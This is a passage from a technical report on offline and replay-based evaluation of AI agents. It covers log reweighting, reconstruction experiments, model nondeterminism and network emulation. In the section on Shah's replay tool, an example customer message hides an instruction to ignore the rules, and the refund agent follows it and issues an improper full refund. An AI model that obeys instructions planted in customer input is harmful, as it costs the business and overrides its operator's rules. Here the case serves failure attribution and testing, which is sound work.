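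A queue involves both kinds of condition. In another of Alomar and colleagues' examples, an agent assigns jobs to servers of different speeds. A job of size *S* on a server with speed *r* takes *S*/*r* seconds, plus the time needed for the jobs ahead of it. The job's size is exogenous, but the time it takes depends on which server the agent chooses and where it sent earlier jobs. If a job of 12 units took 3 seconds on a server that processes 4 units per second, it would take 6 seconds on one that processes 2, and a replay that returned the recorded 3 seconds would make the slower server look just as good. A refund agent that is one of thousands of customers of a payment service hardly lengthens the queue, so the shop can reasonably treat a recorded delay as exogenous, unless a new version of the agent sends ten times as many requests.

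A driver who braked because the recorded car cut in will brake again in the replay, even if the tested car stays in its lane. If the tested car cuts in where the recorded one did not, the recorded driver does not slow down. The tester can reuse where the driver was heading, but not the braking, because it was a response to the recorded car.

Likewise, a customer's order and her reason for returning it exist before the conversation begins, while her replies depend on what the agent asks. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, fixes part of its simulated users' behaviour by drawing a sequence of personas for each task before any agent runs. All eleven agents then face the same sequence on each of the 72 tasks. This keeps the comparison paired while letting the conversations differ. But it treats changes in the user's manner as independent of the agent, and a real customer may lose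 patience because the agent has asked her the same question twice.

### Keeping the events where the new policy agrees with the log

Even when conditions do depend on the agent, the recorded response is correct if the new agent takes the recorded action. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) built an estimator on this fact in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*. They wanted to choose which article to show each visitor to Yahoo!'s front page. A log shows whether the visitor clicked the article they saw, but not whether they would have clicked the others.

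The method needs a log in which the site chose each article at random. The tester goes through the log one visitor at a time and has the new policy choose an article. If the choice matches the article in the log, the tester keeps the event and counts any click. Otherwise, the tester discards the event, and the policy gets no information from it. The estimate is the average number of clicks per kept event.

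This works because the old system chose articles at random. When it picks uniformly from *K* articles, each event is kept with probability 1/*K*, whoever the visitor is and whatever the new policy chooses, so the kept visitors are a fair sample of all visitors. If the old system had shown sports articles only to sports fans, a policy that shows sports to everyone would be tested only on fans, and its estimated click rate would be too high. With 10 articles and 100,000 recorded events, about 10,000 events remain, with a standard deviation of 95. If the click rate is 5%, its standard error is about 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.07 if the policy had served all 100,000 visitors live.

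Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, under several assumptions. The log must contain independent events from an unchanging population, so what one visitor saw cannot affect the next. The site must have chosen uniformly at random from a fixed set of actions, although a modified method works with other ways of choosing at random but discards more data. Exact unbiasedness also requires a log long enough to collect a chosen number of matching events. With a finite log, the number of matches varies and the estimate may be slightly biased, but for a fixed policy the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the log's length.

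They then compared the estimates with live results, using about 40 million events recorded on ten days in November 2009. The estimated and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole, even though articles came and went, which breaks one of the assumptions. Live visitors often saw the same winning article several times and probably became less likely to click, while visitors in the random log usually saw a different article each time. To correct for this, Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of one article by the same person as a single visit.

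The method works less well for policies that learn as they go. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that discarding nine events out of ten makes the world appear to change ten times as fast. A news article may stay active for two days, but with 10 articles to choose from, a policy under test would receive only about five hours' worth of visitors before the article disappeared. A policy that needs a day to learn what people like would do worse in the replay than on the live site.

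When a tester compares two new policies, the estimator also loses the benefit of pairing wherever the policies choose different articles. At most one of them can match the log, so the comparison rests on different visitors. Events where both choose the same article don't help distinguish the policies, because both keep or discard the same events and get the same clicks.

### From one decision to fifty

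Agents make many decisions in a row, so the same method requires the new agent to choose the logged action at every step. If the old agent chose at random among 10 actions at each of five steps, only one run in 100,000 would match throughout. A shop also would not let its refund agent act at random.

Suppose instead that the log comes from an ordinary version of the agent, and the new version chooses the same action 90% of the time at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of staying on the recorded path for 50 steps is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. On average, the new version would match nine actions before its first divergence.

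| Agreement at each step | On the path after 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose that half the refunds are routine, with 99% agreement at each step, and half are difficult, with 81%. Average agreement is still 90%, but about 30% of runs now stay on the path for 50 steps. Almost all of these are routine refunds, so the higher share doesn't help in judging how the new version handles difficult ones. Real agents may diverge much sooner than any row of the table suggests. In *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026), switching a coding agent to a different model early in a task changed the next action about three times out of four.

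### Reweighting the log

A tester can use more of the log by giving each run a weight, a method known as importance weighting or importance sampling. The weight for one decision is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it:

$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose the old refund agent pays at once in 20% of cases and asks for a photograph in the other 80%. Paying at once satisfies 90% of customers, and asking for a photograph satisfies 60%. A new version would pay at once in 60% of cases and ask for a photograph in the other 40%. In 1,000 recorded cases, the old agent paid 200 customers at once, and 180 of them were satisfied. It asked the other 800 for a photograph, and 480 of them were satisfied. The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for paying at once and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for asking for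 a photograph. The estimate for the new version is (3 × 180 + 0.5 × 480)/1,000 = 78%, which matches its true satisfaction rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%. The method requires the old agent to have tried every action that the new one might take. If the old agent never offered store credit, weighting the recorded cases cannot estimate how customers would have responded to it.

The alternative is to fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action and use it to score the new policy. This varies less from sample to sample, but if the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong by an amount that the tester cannot easily determine. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two methods:

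$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+w\,\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

Here *r* is the recorded outcome, *R̂* is the model's prediction for the recorded action, and *V̂* is its prediction for the new policy as a whole. If the shop's model predicts 80% satisfaction with immediate refunds, 10 points below the recorded rate, it predicts 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72% for the new version. Immediate refunds make up 20% of the log and have a weight of 3, so the correction adds 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6 points and brings the estimate back to 78%. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is accurate if either the outcome model or the old policy's probabilities are good.

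For a sequence of decisions, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. In the refund example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2 for one decision and doubles with each further decision of the same kind. Dividing the number of recorded runs by this average gives a rough effective sample size. A million recorded runs are equivalent to about 980 if each contains 10 such decisions, and to about one if each contains 20. The estimate is still correct on average, but a few runs with very large weights determine it. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance "easily grows exponentially" with the length of the run, and *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that it must grow exponentially under some additional assumptions.

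Importance weighting can still work for a slight adjustment to an agent, even when it fails for a new model. If the old agent chooses evenly between two actions and the new one chooses 60–40, the average squared weight is only 1.04 per decision. After 50 decisions, the log's effective sample size is still about one-seventh of its actual size.

Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by applying the correction at each step, from last to first. A good model keeps the corrections small, so large weights distort the estimate less. But even a perfect model of the average outcome removes only the variance that comes from the old agent's random choice of actions, so the estimate can still vary widely if customers and tools are unpredictable. Other methods avoid the long product of weights by estimating how much more often the new agent reaches each state than the old one did.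 *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines such a ratio with a model of outcomes. These methods work best when different runs pass through the same states, but two customer conversations almost never contain the same text.

Free text is hard to weight even within a single step. A language model writes its reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so the probability of the whole reply is a product over tokens. If the new version gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% lower than the old version did, the weight for that reply is 0.95<sup>200</sup>, or about 1 in 29,000. *OTROPE* (2026) gives this as one reason importance weighting becomes unreliable for language models, and adds that companies offering models over the internet often do not supply the probabilities. The weights also treat "Your refund is on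 its way" and "I've sent your refund" as entirely different actions. A tester could group replies by the tool call that comes with them, but would then have to assume that the wording does not affect the customer.

### What has to respond to the agent

Testing a single decision is easier when the agent is a language model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the standard theory assumes the tester cannot run the new policy, whereas generating text is cheap and grading it is expensive. In an open-loop test, the shop can have an expert grade the new version's actual reply. This test is sound and needs no importance weights if the input is exogenous and the grade concerns only that reply.

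The method does not extend to the next message, because running the new agent produces its action but not the world's response. Each later step that depends on the agent's action needs either a model of the response or a real environment. Sometimes the model is a known rule. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) tests policies for ordering stock by replaying recorded demand, prices, costs and delivery times, which the orders don't affect, and simulating the quantities that the orders change. Similarly, a refund test can use a working copy of the order database to simulate the changes the agent makes.

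If the recording shows only the combined effect of the conditions and the action, the tester has to infer the conditions first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that works out which hidden conditions are consistent with the recorded run, holds them fixed, and simulates the new version of the agent from the start. Suppose a payment service rejected a refund. If the service was down, the new version should face the same outage. If the amount was too large, a new version that requests the correct amount should succeed. One recorded rejection may not be enough to tell which happened, so the method keeps a probability for each explanation.

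The simulated conditions should also stay aligned after the two versions of the agent act differently, or the benefit of pairing disappears. If a simulator takes its random failures from a single list in order, one extra lookup by the new version shifts every later failure. Sakib instead ties each random number to the tool, the item and how many times the agent has made that request. The second lookup of order 102 then draws the same number in both runs, whatever else the agents did, though its effect may still depend on their earlier actions.

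There is no known rule for how a customer will answer, but researchers can train a model to predict the response, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does for the environments of language-model agents. That study evaluates each method by whether it ranks policies in the right order, not by whether it predicts their scores. A good result could help a shop choose between two versions of its agent, but would not show whether the better one is good enough to release.

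## Reconstruction experiments: the same agent, then a different one

To find out how version B would have handled the second half of a recorded refund, a shop has to rebuild the situation version A had reached at the halfway point. The rebuilt situation may be slightly wrong, and version A might have carried on differently on a second run. Either one can look like a difference between the versions. Several experiments from 2026 measured these effects by repeating recorded actions without a model, running the same model again, and handing the run to a different model.

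### Repeating the recorded actions

The audit by Liu and Lu covers the simplest case. It used AppWorld, a simulated world in which agents write short pieces of code to operate apps such as a phone, a payment service and a music player. Liu and Lu took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each run, they started a fresh copy of AppWorld and executed the archived code unchanged, without calling a model. They did this twice under the declared settings, which fix the random seed once at the start, and twice while resetting the random-number generator before every step, for a total of 284 attempts.

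A run counted as reproduced if both attempts matched the original in three ways: the printed output, the changes to the database, and the verdict of AppWorld's checker, including how many tests passed and failed. The number of runs that qualify, out of 71, depends on how much of this a tester requires:

| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
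| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One run never finished within the time limit, so its final state is unknown under both settings.

Under the strictest check, the two settings differ by 26 runs. Most of this gap comes from login tokens, the codes an app issues when a user signs in. AppWorld draws each token's expiry time at random, so a random number generator at a different point in its sequence produces a different token, and the printed text no longer matches. Under the declared settings, 25 runs failed the check for this reason. When Liu and Lu let the recorded code continue anyway, 24 of them ended with the correct database and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. The gap then shrinks to four runs.

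The tester can ignore the token text when the code is fixed in advance. But a live agent reads the text before it chooses its next action, and Liu and Lu warn that the agent could react to the change.

In the four remaining runs, the printed output and the verdict matched the original but the database did not. Liu and Lu compared the stored rows and confirmed that the phone app's data differed, including its user records and text messages. In the shop example, the customer's record would be wrong even though the conversation and the test result looked right.

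Two replays can pass all three checks and still differ. In one run with 65 steps and 20 logins, both settings met every check and the stored rows matched, but the random-number generators had stopped at different points. Liu and Lu then made one more call to each copy, the same request for a password-reset code. Both copies gave the same reply but stored different codes. When the researchers set both generators to the same value just before the call, the codes matched. The difference is harmless, since either code would work.

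A second test on the same run found a difference that matters. The declared settings had produced 20 different login tokens, while resetting the generator had produced the same token every time. The researchers logged out with the latest token and then tried to use the first one. In the copy with different tokens, the first token still worked and the program added a playlist. In the other copy, the two tokens were identical, so the logout had cancelled both and the app refused the requests. Whether an agent had a working login would therefore depend on which copy it continued from.

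The order of the checks also matters, because AppWorld's checker can change which copy of the data the export tool reads. If Liu and Lu had run the checker before exporting the database, the strict counts would have fallen from 42 to 35 and from 68 to 58, even though the original data had not changed.

These counts describe one agent and one old version of AppWorld, and many of the tasks are related. Resetting the generator happened to match the archive better, but Liu and Lu do not know how the original program handled its random numbers and do not recommend the reset as a general method. They also tried 12 cases from a second environment, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and found no discrepancies, though they chose the cases by hand and most of the calls were simple file operations. No model took part in the audit, so it cannot show whether hidden differences would change what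 a live agent does or which of two agents looks better.

### Copies that agree with each other and are still wrong

Comparing several copies of a reconstruction with each other can miss every difference from the original run, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They used an environment whose tools fail at random, and a fixed script in place of a model. At 24 points they saved the environment's state, restored it in five new processes that all started from the same random seed, and let the script continue. The five copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time.

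The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so every copy started the sequence from the beginning, even though the original run had already used some of it. In a refund test, the payment service would fail at a different moment in the copies than in the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, the restored runs matched the original at all 24 points.

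The final grade was the same in every comparison because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A tester who looked only at grades would have concluded the reconstruction was perfect. A model might instead stop after the first failure and apologise to the customer.

When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored AppWorld from saved database files, the program ignored the restored files without raising an error and kept using the copies it already held in memory. They recommend that researchers measure how often a restored run agrees with the original and publish that figure before drawing conclusions from replays. They report that none of the methods they reviewed for explaining agent failures does this, although several already restart agents from the middle of a run.

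### Why a model may not repeat itself at temperature 0

Even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that the model will make the same choice again. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token, but computers round the results of additions, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant figures, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token.

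The order can change because a company that runs a model over the internet processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the hardware groups the additions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an explanation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that this is the main reason almost all such services give varying answers. The company rejects the more common explanation, which combines rounding with parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, because the calculations in a typical model don't depend on which processor finishes first.

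A rounding error changes the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a refund agent's model gives a probability of 0.99 to looking up the order, the agent will almost certainly look it up every time. If the model gives 0.45 to asking for a photograph and 0.44 to paying at once, a tiny error could reverse the choice, and the rest of the run would then build on a different message.

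Agents make so many choices that a near tie between options usually comes early. The 60,000 coding runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated identical runs of agents that place medical orders. In three of its four test settings, the median divergence came at the first step. Some of these agents placed different orders in different runs, but the test's verdict stayed the same.

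Setting the temperature to 0 can also make the agent worse without making it more consistent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, the spread between passes never shrank at temperature 0, and in some cases it grew. One coding model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0, while another, Devstral-2, scored about 64% at both. A shop that tests its agent at temperature 0 may therefore get results that don't reflect how the agent performs for customers.

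Testers have more control if they run the model themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated 34 calls on a server they controlled, and all 34 gave identical results. When they repeated requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same random seed, none of the four pairs they could compare matched. Four pairs is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed, but either way a tester who cannot see inside the service cannot count on getting the same output again.

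### Measuring how often the model repeats itself

Shah (2026) measures this uncertainty in *Causal Agent Replay*. His tool replays a recorded run and reports an action-match rate, or how often the model chooses the recorded action when it is given the same situation again. He reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeats its actions exactly. He treats variation as normal for hosted models, and notes that some of the newest do not let the user set a temperature.

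The tool is meant to find which step caused a failure. It uses resampling, which keeps the recorded history fixed and has the model generate the next step again. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent decided to make it one step earlier.

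Suppose the tool resamples each step 20 times and lets the agent continue to the end every time. The results might look like this:

| Step resampled | Improper refunds in 20 continuations |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 12 |
| Decide to refund | 12 |
| Issue the refund | 20 |
| Write the confirmation | 20 |

The first step appears to matter as much as the second, but only because resampling it also resamples the refund decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Here, that step is the decision to refund, because the agent always pays after making it.

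This rule fails when two steps cause the failure only in combination, so Shah adds a second method, based on the Shapley value from game theory, that divides responsibility between them. He tested both methods on small artificial models whose causes he had set himself. In one, two steps shared a total effect of 0.91, and the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the arithmetic works when the cause is known, but not how well the tool explains the failures of real agents, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. He also gives no figure for the action-match rate, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp note, so the paper explains how to measure repetition but not how much to expect.

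### Changing one action and keeping the model

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether one model can repair another model's failed run by changing a single action. The runs take place in a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. An agent may recover when it simply runs again, so a test of a repair has to subtract those recoveries. The benchmark does this with a control that Canale and Soulis liken to a placebo.

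To rebuild a situation, the program executes the recorded actions from the start and checks that every response matches the recording byte for byte. It then carries out the proposed replacement action, and the original agent continues from there on its own. It also rebuilds the same situation with the agent's original action, which is the placebo. Each version runs five times. If *a*′ is the replacement for the original action *a*<sub>t</sub> at step *t*, and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

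$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

One failed run shows why the second term matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its confirmation email was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a corrected email at step 43. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one out of five under the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Another model proposed a different refund amount at step 42. All five continuations failed, while the original action at that step led to success in three out of five, so the score was −60. Without the placebo, the second model's answer would look useless rather than harmful.

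Across 62 failed runs, restarting at a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time, so a model that changed nothing would score that much if the placebo were not subtracted. The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 55.8% before the placebo was subtracted and 51.3 points after. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is not reliable.

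The recovery rate also depends on where the agent restarts. Canale and Soulis chose these 62 runs because the agents rarely recovered when restarted just before their first irreversible action, where the average recovery rate was 3.5%. At random steps, it was about eight times higher. Part of the increase may come from how they selected the runs, since a run can fail five times in a row by bad luck. Still, a tester cannot assume that the noise floor measured at one point in a run holds at another. The recovery rate also differs between systems. According to Canale and Soulis, only 6.9% of the failures that Luan and colleagues collected turned into successes when the agents ran again without help.

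The same benchmark compares explaining a failure afterwards with preventing it. In the second test, a supervising model watches the recorded run one step at a time and may replace one action just before the agent does something irreversible. Nobody tells it whether the run will fail. Three of the four models that took both tests showed no detectable difference between their scores. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 45.2 points at explaining failures and 30.6 at preventing them. It often intervened early by making the agent read a document, and the agent could repeat its mistake later. A shop that chose a supervising model by how well it explains past failures might therefore choose badly, though this evidence comes from one model and one simulated shop.

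### Handing the run to a different model

In ReplayRCA, the original agent always finishes the run. Gonuguntla's *The Replay Gap* tests what happens when another model takes over. This question arises with routers, programs that save money by sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Testers often evaluate a router by looking up answers that each model gave earlier. This method is sound for single questions, but it ignores divergence in an agent's run.

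Gonuguntla used coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, and two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both models were quantized, meaning their parameters were stored at reduced precision to save memory. Both ran at temperature 0 for up to 50 steps per run.

One model first worked on a task until it finished or ran out of steps. Gonuguntla then picked the points 30% and 70% of the way through that run. At each point, her program started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment), reran the recorded commands up to that point, and loaded the recorded conversation. The other model took over in one branch, and the original model continued in a control branch, to show how much the run would have changed without a switch. She repeated this for 30 tasks at a time, with each model taking over from the other and under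 three sets of conditions, which produced 717 branches from about 900 runs.

The rebuilt environments were close to the originals. Of 11,702 repeated commands, all but one returned the same status code as in the recording. Large reconstruction errors are therefore unlikely, but this check is weaker than comparing stored data because a status code shows only whether a command succeeded.

To compare a branch with the original run, Gonuguntla counted how many commands one would have to add, remove or replace to turn one list into the other, then divided by the length of the longer list. This distance is 0 when both lists have the same commands in the same order, and 1 when no commands line up. She also measured how much of the recording stayed valid, as the share of the original run's remaining commands that came before the first difference.

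| Takeover | Distance, same model | Distance, other model | Still valid, same model | Still valid, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large, at 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27% | 3% |
| Small to large, at 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 63% | 34% |
| Large to small, at 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 74% | 8% |
| Large to small, at 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 86% | 39% |

Changing the model produced a statistically significant increase in distance in all four cases, by 0.25 to 0.66 above the control. After early changes, the new model's first command differed from the recording about 75% of the time, compared with 35% in the small model's controls and 6% in the large model's. Late changes had a smaller effect, perhaps because the second model took over work that was already partly done.

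Most of the loss behind the 3% figure came from the small model's failure to repeat itself. In the control, where the small model continued its own run from the early point, only 27% of the recording stayed valid, so the change of model accounts for only the last 24 percentage points of the loss. The opposite direction gives cleaner evidence of the effect of changing models, because 74% of the recording stayed valid for the same model and 8% after the change, a difference of 66 points.

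The two models differed in size and in how they were compressed. Under the same settings, half of the large model's controls never diverged from the recording, while more than 90% of the small model's did. Gonuguntla attributes this to the compression format and the software that ran the models. A team that measures the noise floor on one server therefore has to measure it again on another.

The validity measure compares the exact text of commands, so listing a folder with an extra option counts as a difference even though it changes no file. The recorded results might still be correct for the next command. The usable share of the recording is therefore probably higher than 3% or 8%, though the new model would still have read different text.

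### Predicting the result from old logs

Gonuguntla found five branches whose outcome differed from the original run's. All five followed a change of model, and none of the 359 controls changed its outcome. In three of the five, the large model took over and solved a task that the small one had failed. In the other two, both on the same task, the small model took over and failed a task that the large one had solved.

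These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. If outcome changes were equally likely in both kinds of branch, all five would occur in the branches with a different model about 3% of the time. But the five cases come from only three tasks, and if each task counts once, the chance rises to one in eight. The controls also had little opportunity to change, because the original runs solved between 0% and 3% of their tasks, and a model that fails that often will almost always fail again.

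Gonuguntla then tested whether old logs could have predicted the outcomes. For each change of model, she used a simple rule, which she calls log stitching: the second model is predicted to get the same result after taking over as it got when it worked on the same task alone from the start. A given benchmark may not use this exact rule, but any method that predicts the outcome of a mid-run change from separate logs has to make a similar assumption.

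Log stitching predicted the outcome correctly in 351 of 356 cases. Nearly every run failed, so always predicting "failure" would have been right in 353. Log stitching was wrong in all five cases where a success either happened or was predicted. It missed all three rescues and predicted two successes that did not happen. It did correctly predict the two losses, because the small model had also failed that task when working alone.

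The code changes were even harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between predicted and actual changes averaged between 0.00 and 0.11, depending on the kind of takeover. When Gonuguntla used a model's own earlier run to predict what the same model would do, the similarity reached only 0.31 for the small model and 0.53 for the large one. No method that relies on old logs can be expected to do much better than a model's own earlier run.

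### Whether stronger agents would behave the same way

The finding that runs diverge quickly after a change of model is well supported. The divergence appeared in both directions, at both points and in all six sets of runs, and was greater than in the controls each time. The finding concerns only the agents' commands, so it doesn't depend on how many tasks they solved.

The study does not show that replay would rank capable agents in the wrong order, as Gonuguntla acknowledges. Showing that would require comparing replay rankings with live ones, and the two models tested solve too few tasks for that. The 50-step limit may also have distorted the comparison between the models. In one set of runs, the large model ran out of steps on 24 of 30 tasks and the small one on 17, which could make a better model look worse.

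Agents' rankings may stay the same even when their actions differ from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Devstral-2 solved between 61.8% and 65.0% of 500 tasks in each of ten passes with one agent program, although runs in that study typically diverged almost at once. Capable agents may reach the same fix by different routes, and errors on individual tasks may cancel out over a large set. But Devstral-2 was run under live conditions, where the tools responded to whatever it did. A frozen recording would have given it the wrong responses after the first divergence, and the resulting errors might not cancel out.

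Results on individual tasks varied much more than the overall score. Devstral-2 solved 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% in all five, so on about 27% of tasks it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. If Gonuguntla repeated her experiment with an agent this capable, many controls would change their outcome too, and one control per branch would no longer be enough. She would need several continuations on each side, as in ReplayRCA.

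Canale and Soulis had a related difficulty when they tried to add a stronger agent to their benchmark. Qwen 3.8 Flash succeeded on 92% of first attempts at the shop tasks used in this trial. In 210 attempts on 70 tasks, it produced only three failures that recurred when it retried the task. When the researchers restarted those three runs without changing anything, the agent recovered in 60%, 80% and 80% of continuations, so none of them could be used to test a repair. The same procedure had produced 21 usable failures from a weaker agent on 20 of the tasks. As agents improve, testers will need many more recordings to find failures that repeat often enough to study.

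## Network trials: scripted profiles, recorded traces and live connections

Testers can't restore the Internet to an earlier state the way they can restore a database from a backup, so network researchers have long relied on substitutes such as scripted profiles and recorded traces. In some cases they have checked these substitutes against live connections. Most of the programs they tested are much simpler than a language-model agent. A video controller, for example, only chooses the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. It is still an agent as this report uses the term, and researchers can measure exactly how often the video stops.

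In a scripted network profile, the tester sets how long each packet (a small unit of data) takes to arrive (delay), how much that time varies (jitter), what share of packets never arrives (loss), and how much data the connection can carry per second (rate). A program called a network emulator applies these settings to real packets as they pass between two computers, or between two programs on the same computer.

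A recorded trace replaces settings with a record of how a real link behaved. Mahimahi, a tool that Netravali and colleagues published in 2015, can replay the times at which the link was able to deliver a packet. If the trace lists 10, 11 and 30 milliseconds, a packet that reaches the emulator at 12 milliseconds waits until 30. If no packet is waiting at 10, that opportunity is lost. The test is closed-loop, because a program that sends too fast builds up a queue and delays its own packets. The trace also keeps the sudden gaps of a real mobile connection, which a fixed rate would smooth out. The tester has to keep the link full while recording, so that every gap comes from the link and not from an application with nothing to send.

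A live trial is an A/B test in which people use the service over their own connections and the service randomly assigns each of them to one of the programs.

### A testbed for AI traffic on mobile networks

3GPP, the organisation that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, is studying what kind of traffic AI services will produce. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, describes the testbed for this study, which runs AI services under scripted profiles and records both the packets and the application's own log. These are five of the profiles:

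| Profile | Delay each way | Jitter | Loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban 5G | 20 ms | 5 ms | 0.1% | 100 Mbit/s |
| Good Wi-Fi | 30 ms | 10 ms | 0.1% | 50 Mbit/s |
| Edge of a mobile cell | 120 ms | 30 ms | 1% | 5 Mbit/s |
| Congested link | 200 ms | 50 ms | 3% | 1 Mbit/s |
| Geostationary satellite | 340 ms | 15 ms down, 18 ms up | 0.1% down, 0.2% up | 50 Mbit/s down, 3 Mbit/s up |

Some of the agent scenarios involve no language model. Instead, simple programs that always behave the same way pass tasks to each other, so their response times show the effect of the network. Under the satellite profile, a message and its reply should spend 680 milliseconds in transit, and the average task took 687 milliseconds.

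A personal assistant that uses a hosted language model and several tools was much less predictable. Its tasks took 11.4 seconds on average with no emulation, and 9.7 seconds under a profile that adds one millisecond each way. The extra delay cannot have made the assistant faster, and tasks without emulation took anywhere from 5.4 to 31.2 seconds, so the 1.7-second gap between averages means little. The slow profiles had a clearer effect, with averages of 24.4 seconds on the satellite link and 26.6 on the congested link. All 200 tasks still succeeded, which Bouazizi links to the assistant's long time limits. An agent that gave up after 20 seconds would probably have failed some of them.

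Testers also have to decide which link to impair. The program that drives the assistant sends it only 144 bytes per task, but the assistant then sends about 176,000 bytes over the wider network, because its requests to the model repeat the conversation so far and the tool definitions. Applying a profile to the link between the program and the assistant would not affect those requests.

With a hosted model, the tester controls only part of the path. Chat replies from one provider took 19.5 seconds on average without emulation but 9.8 seconds under the urban 5G profile. The testbed completed all runs of one profile before it started the next, so a change in the provider's workload over several hours looks like an effect of the profile. Bouazizi recommends mixing runs of different profiles in random order.

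Running the model locally keeps the provider's workload from affecting the comparison. In this setup, streamed chat replies took 6.9 seconds without emulation and 46% longer on the congested link. Answers to questions about an uploaded video went from 5.0 seconds to about 49.6 seconds. Each upload was about 1.3 megabytes, which takes roughly 10 seconds to send at the profile's limit of 1 Mbit/s, so the limit alone can't explain the increase. The profile also changes delay, jitter and loss, and the test can't separate their effects.

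### When a profile fails to produce the conditions it names

The testbed uses NetEm, the standard network emulator for Linux. Bouazizi examined how it applies the settings and found that the conditions it produces can differ greatly from those in the table.

NetEm creates jitter by drawing a separate delay for each packet, which can change their order. If two packets leave one millisecond apart and draw delays of 24 and 18 milliseconds, the second arrives five milliseconds before the first. The video-technology company ATEME measured this reordering on an earlier version of the profiles. Under the urban 5G profile, whose jitter is only 5 milliseconds, 65% of packets arrived out of order. Real mobile networks can put packets back in order before delivery. Without that step, the sender may treat a late packet as lost and resend it. In ATEME's test of the cell-edge profile, one relay program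 retransmitted 22% to 26% of its packets, and about four-fifths of those retransmissions were unnecessary. Limiting the rate differently reduces the reordering, but it raised the typical delay from about 110 to 167 milliseconds.

The loss settings have a less visible fault. On real networks, losses often come in bursts, so NetEm lets the tester specify a correlation between one packet and the next. It does this by mixing each new random number with the previous result:

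$$x_t=(1-\rho)\,u_t+\rho\,x_{t-1}$$

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, ρ is the correlation, and the emulator drops the packet if *x*<sub>t</sub> is below the loss rate. Mixing pulls the values towards the middle of the range, so very low values almost disappear.

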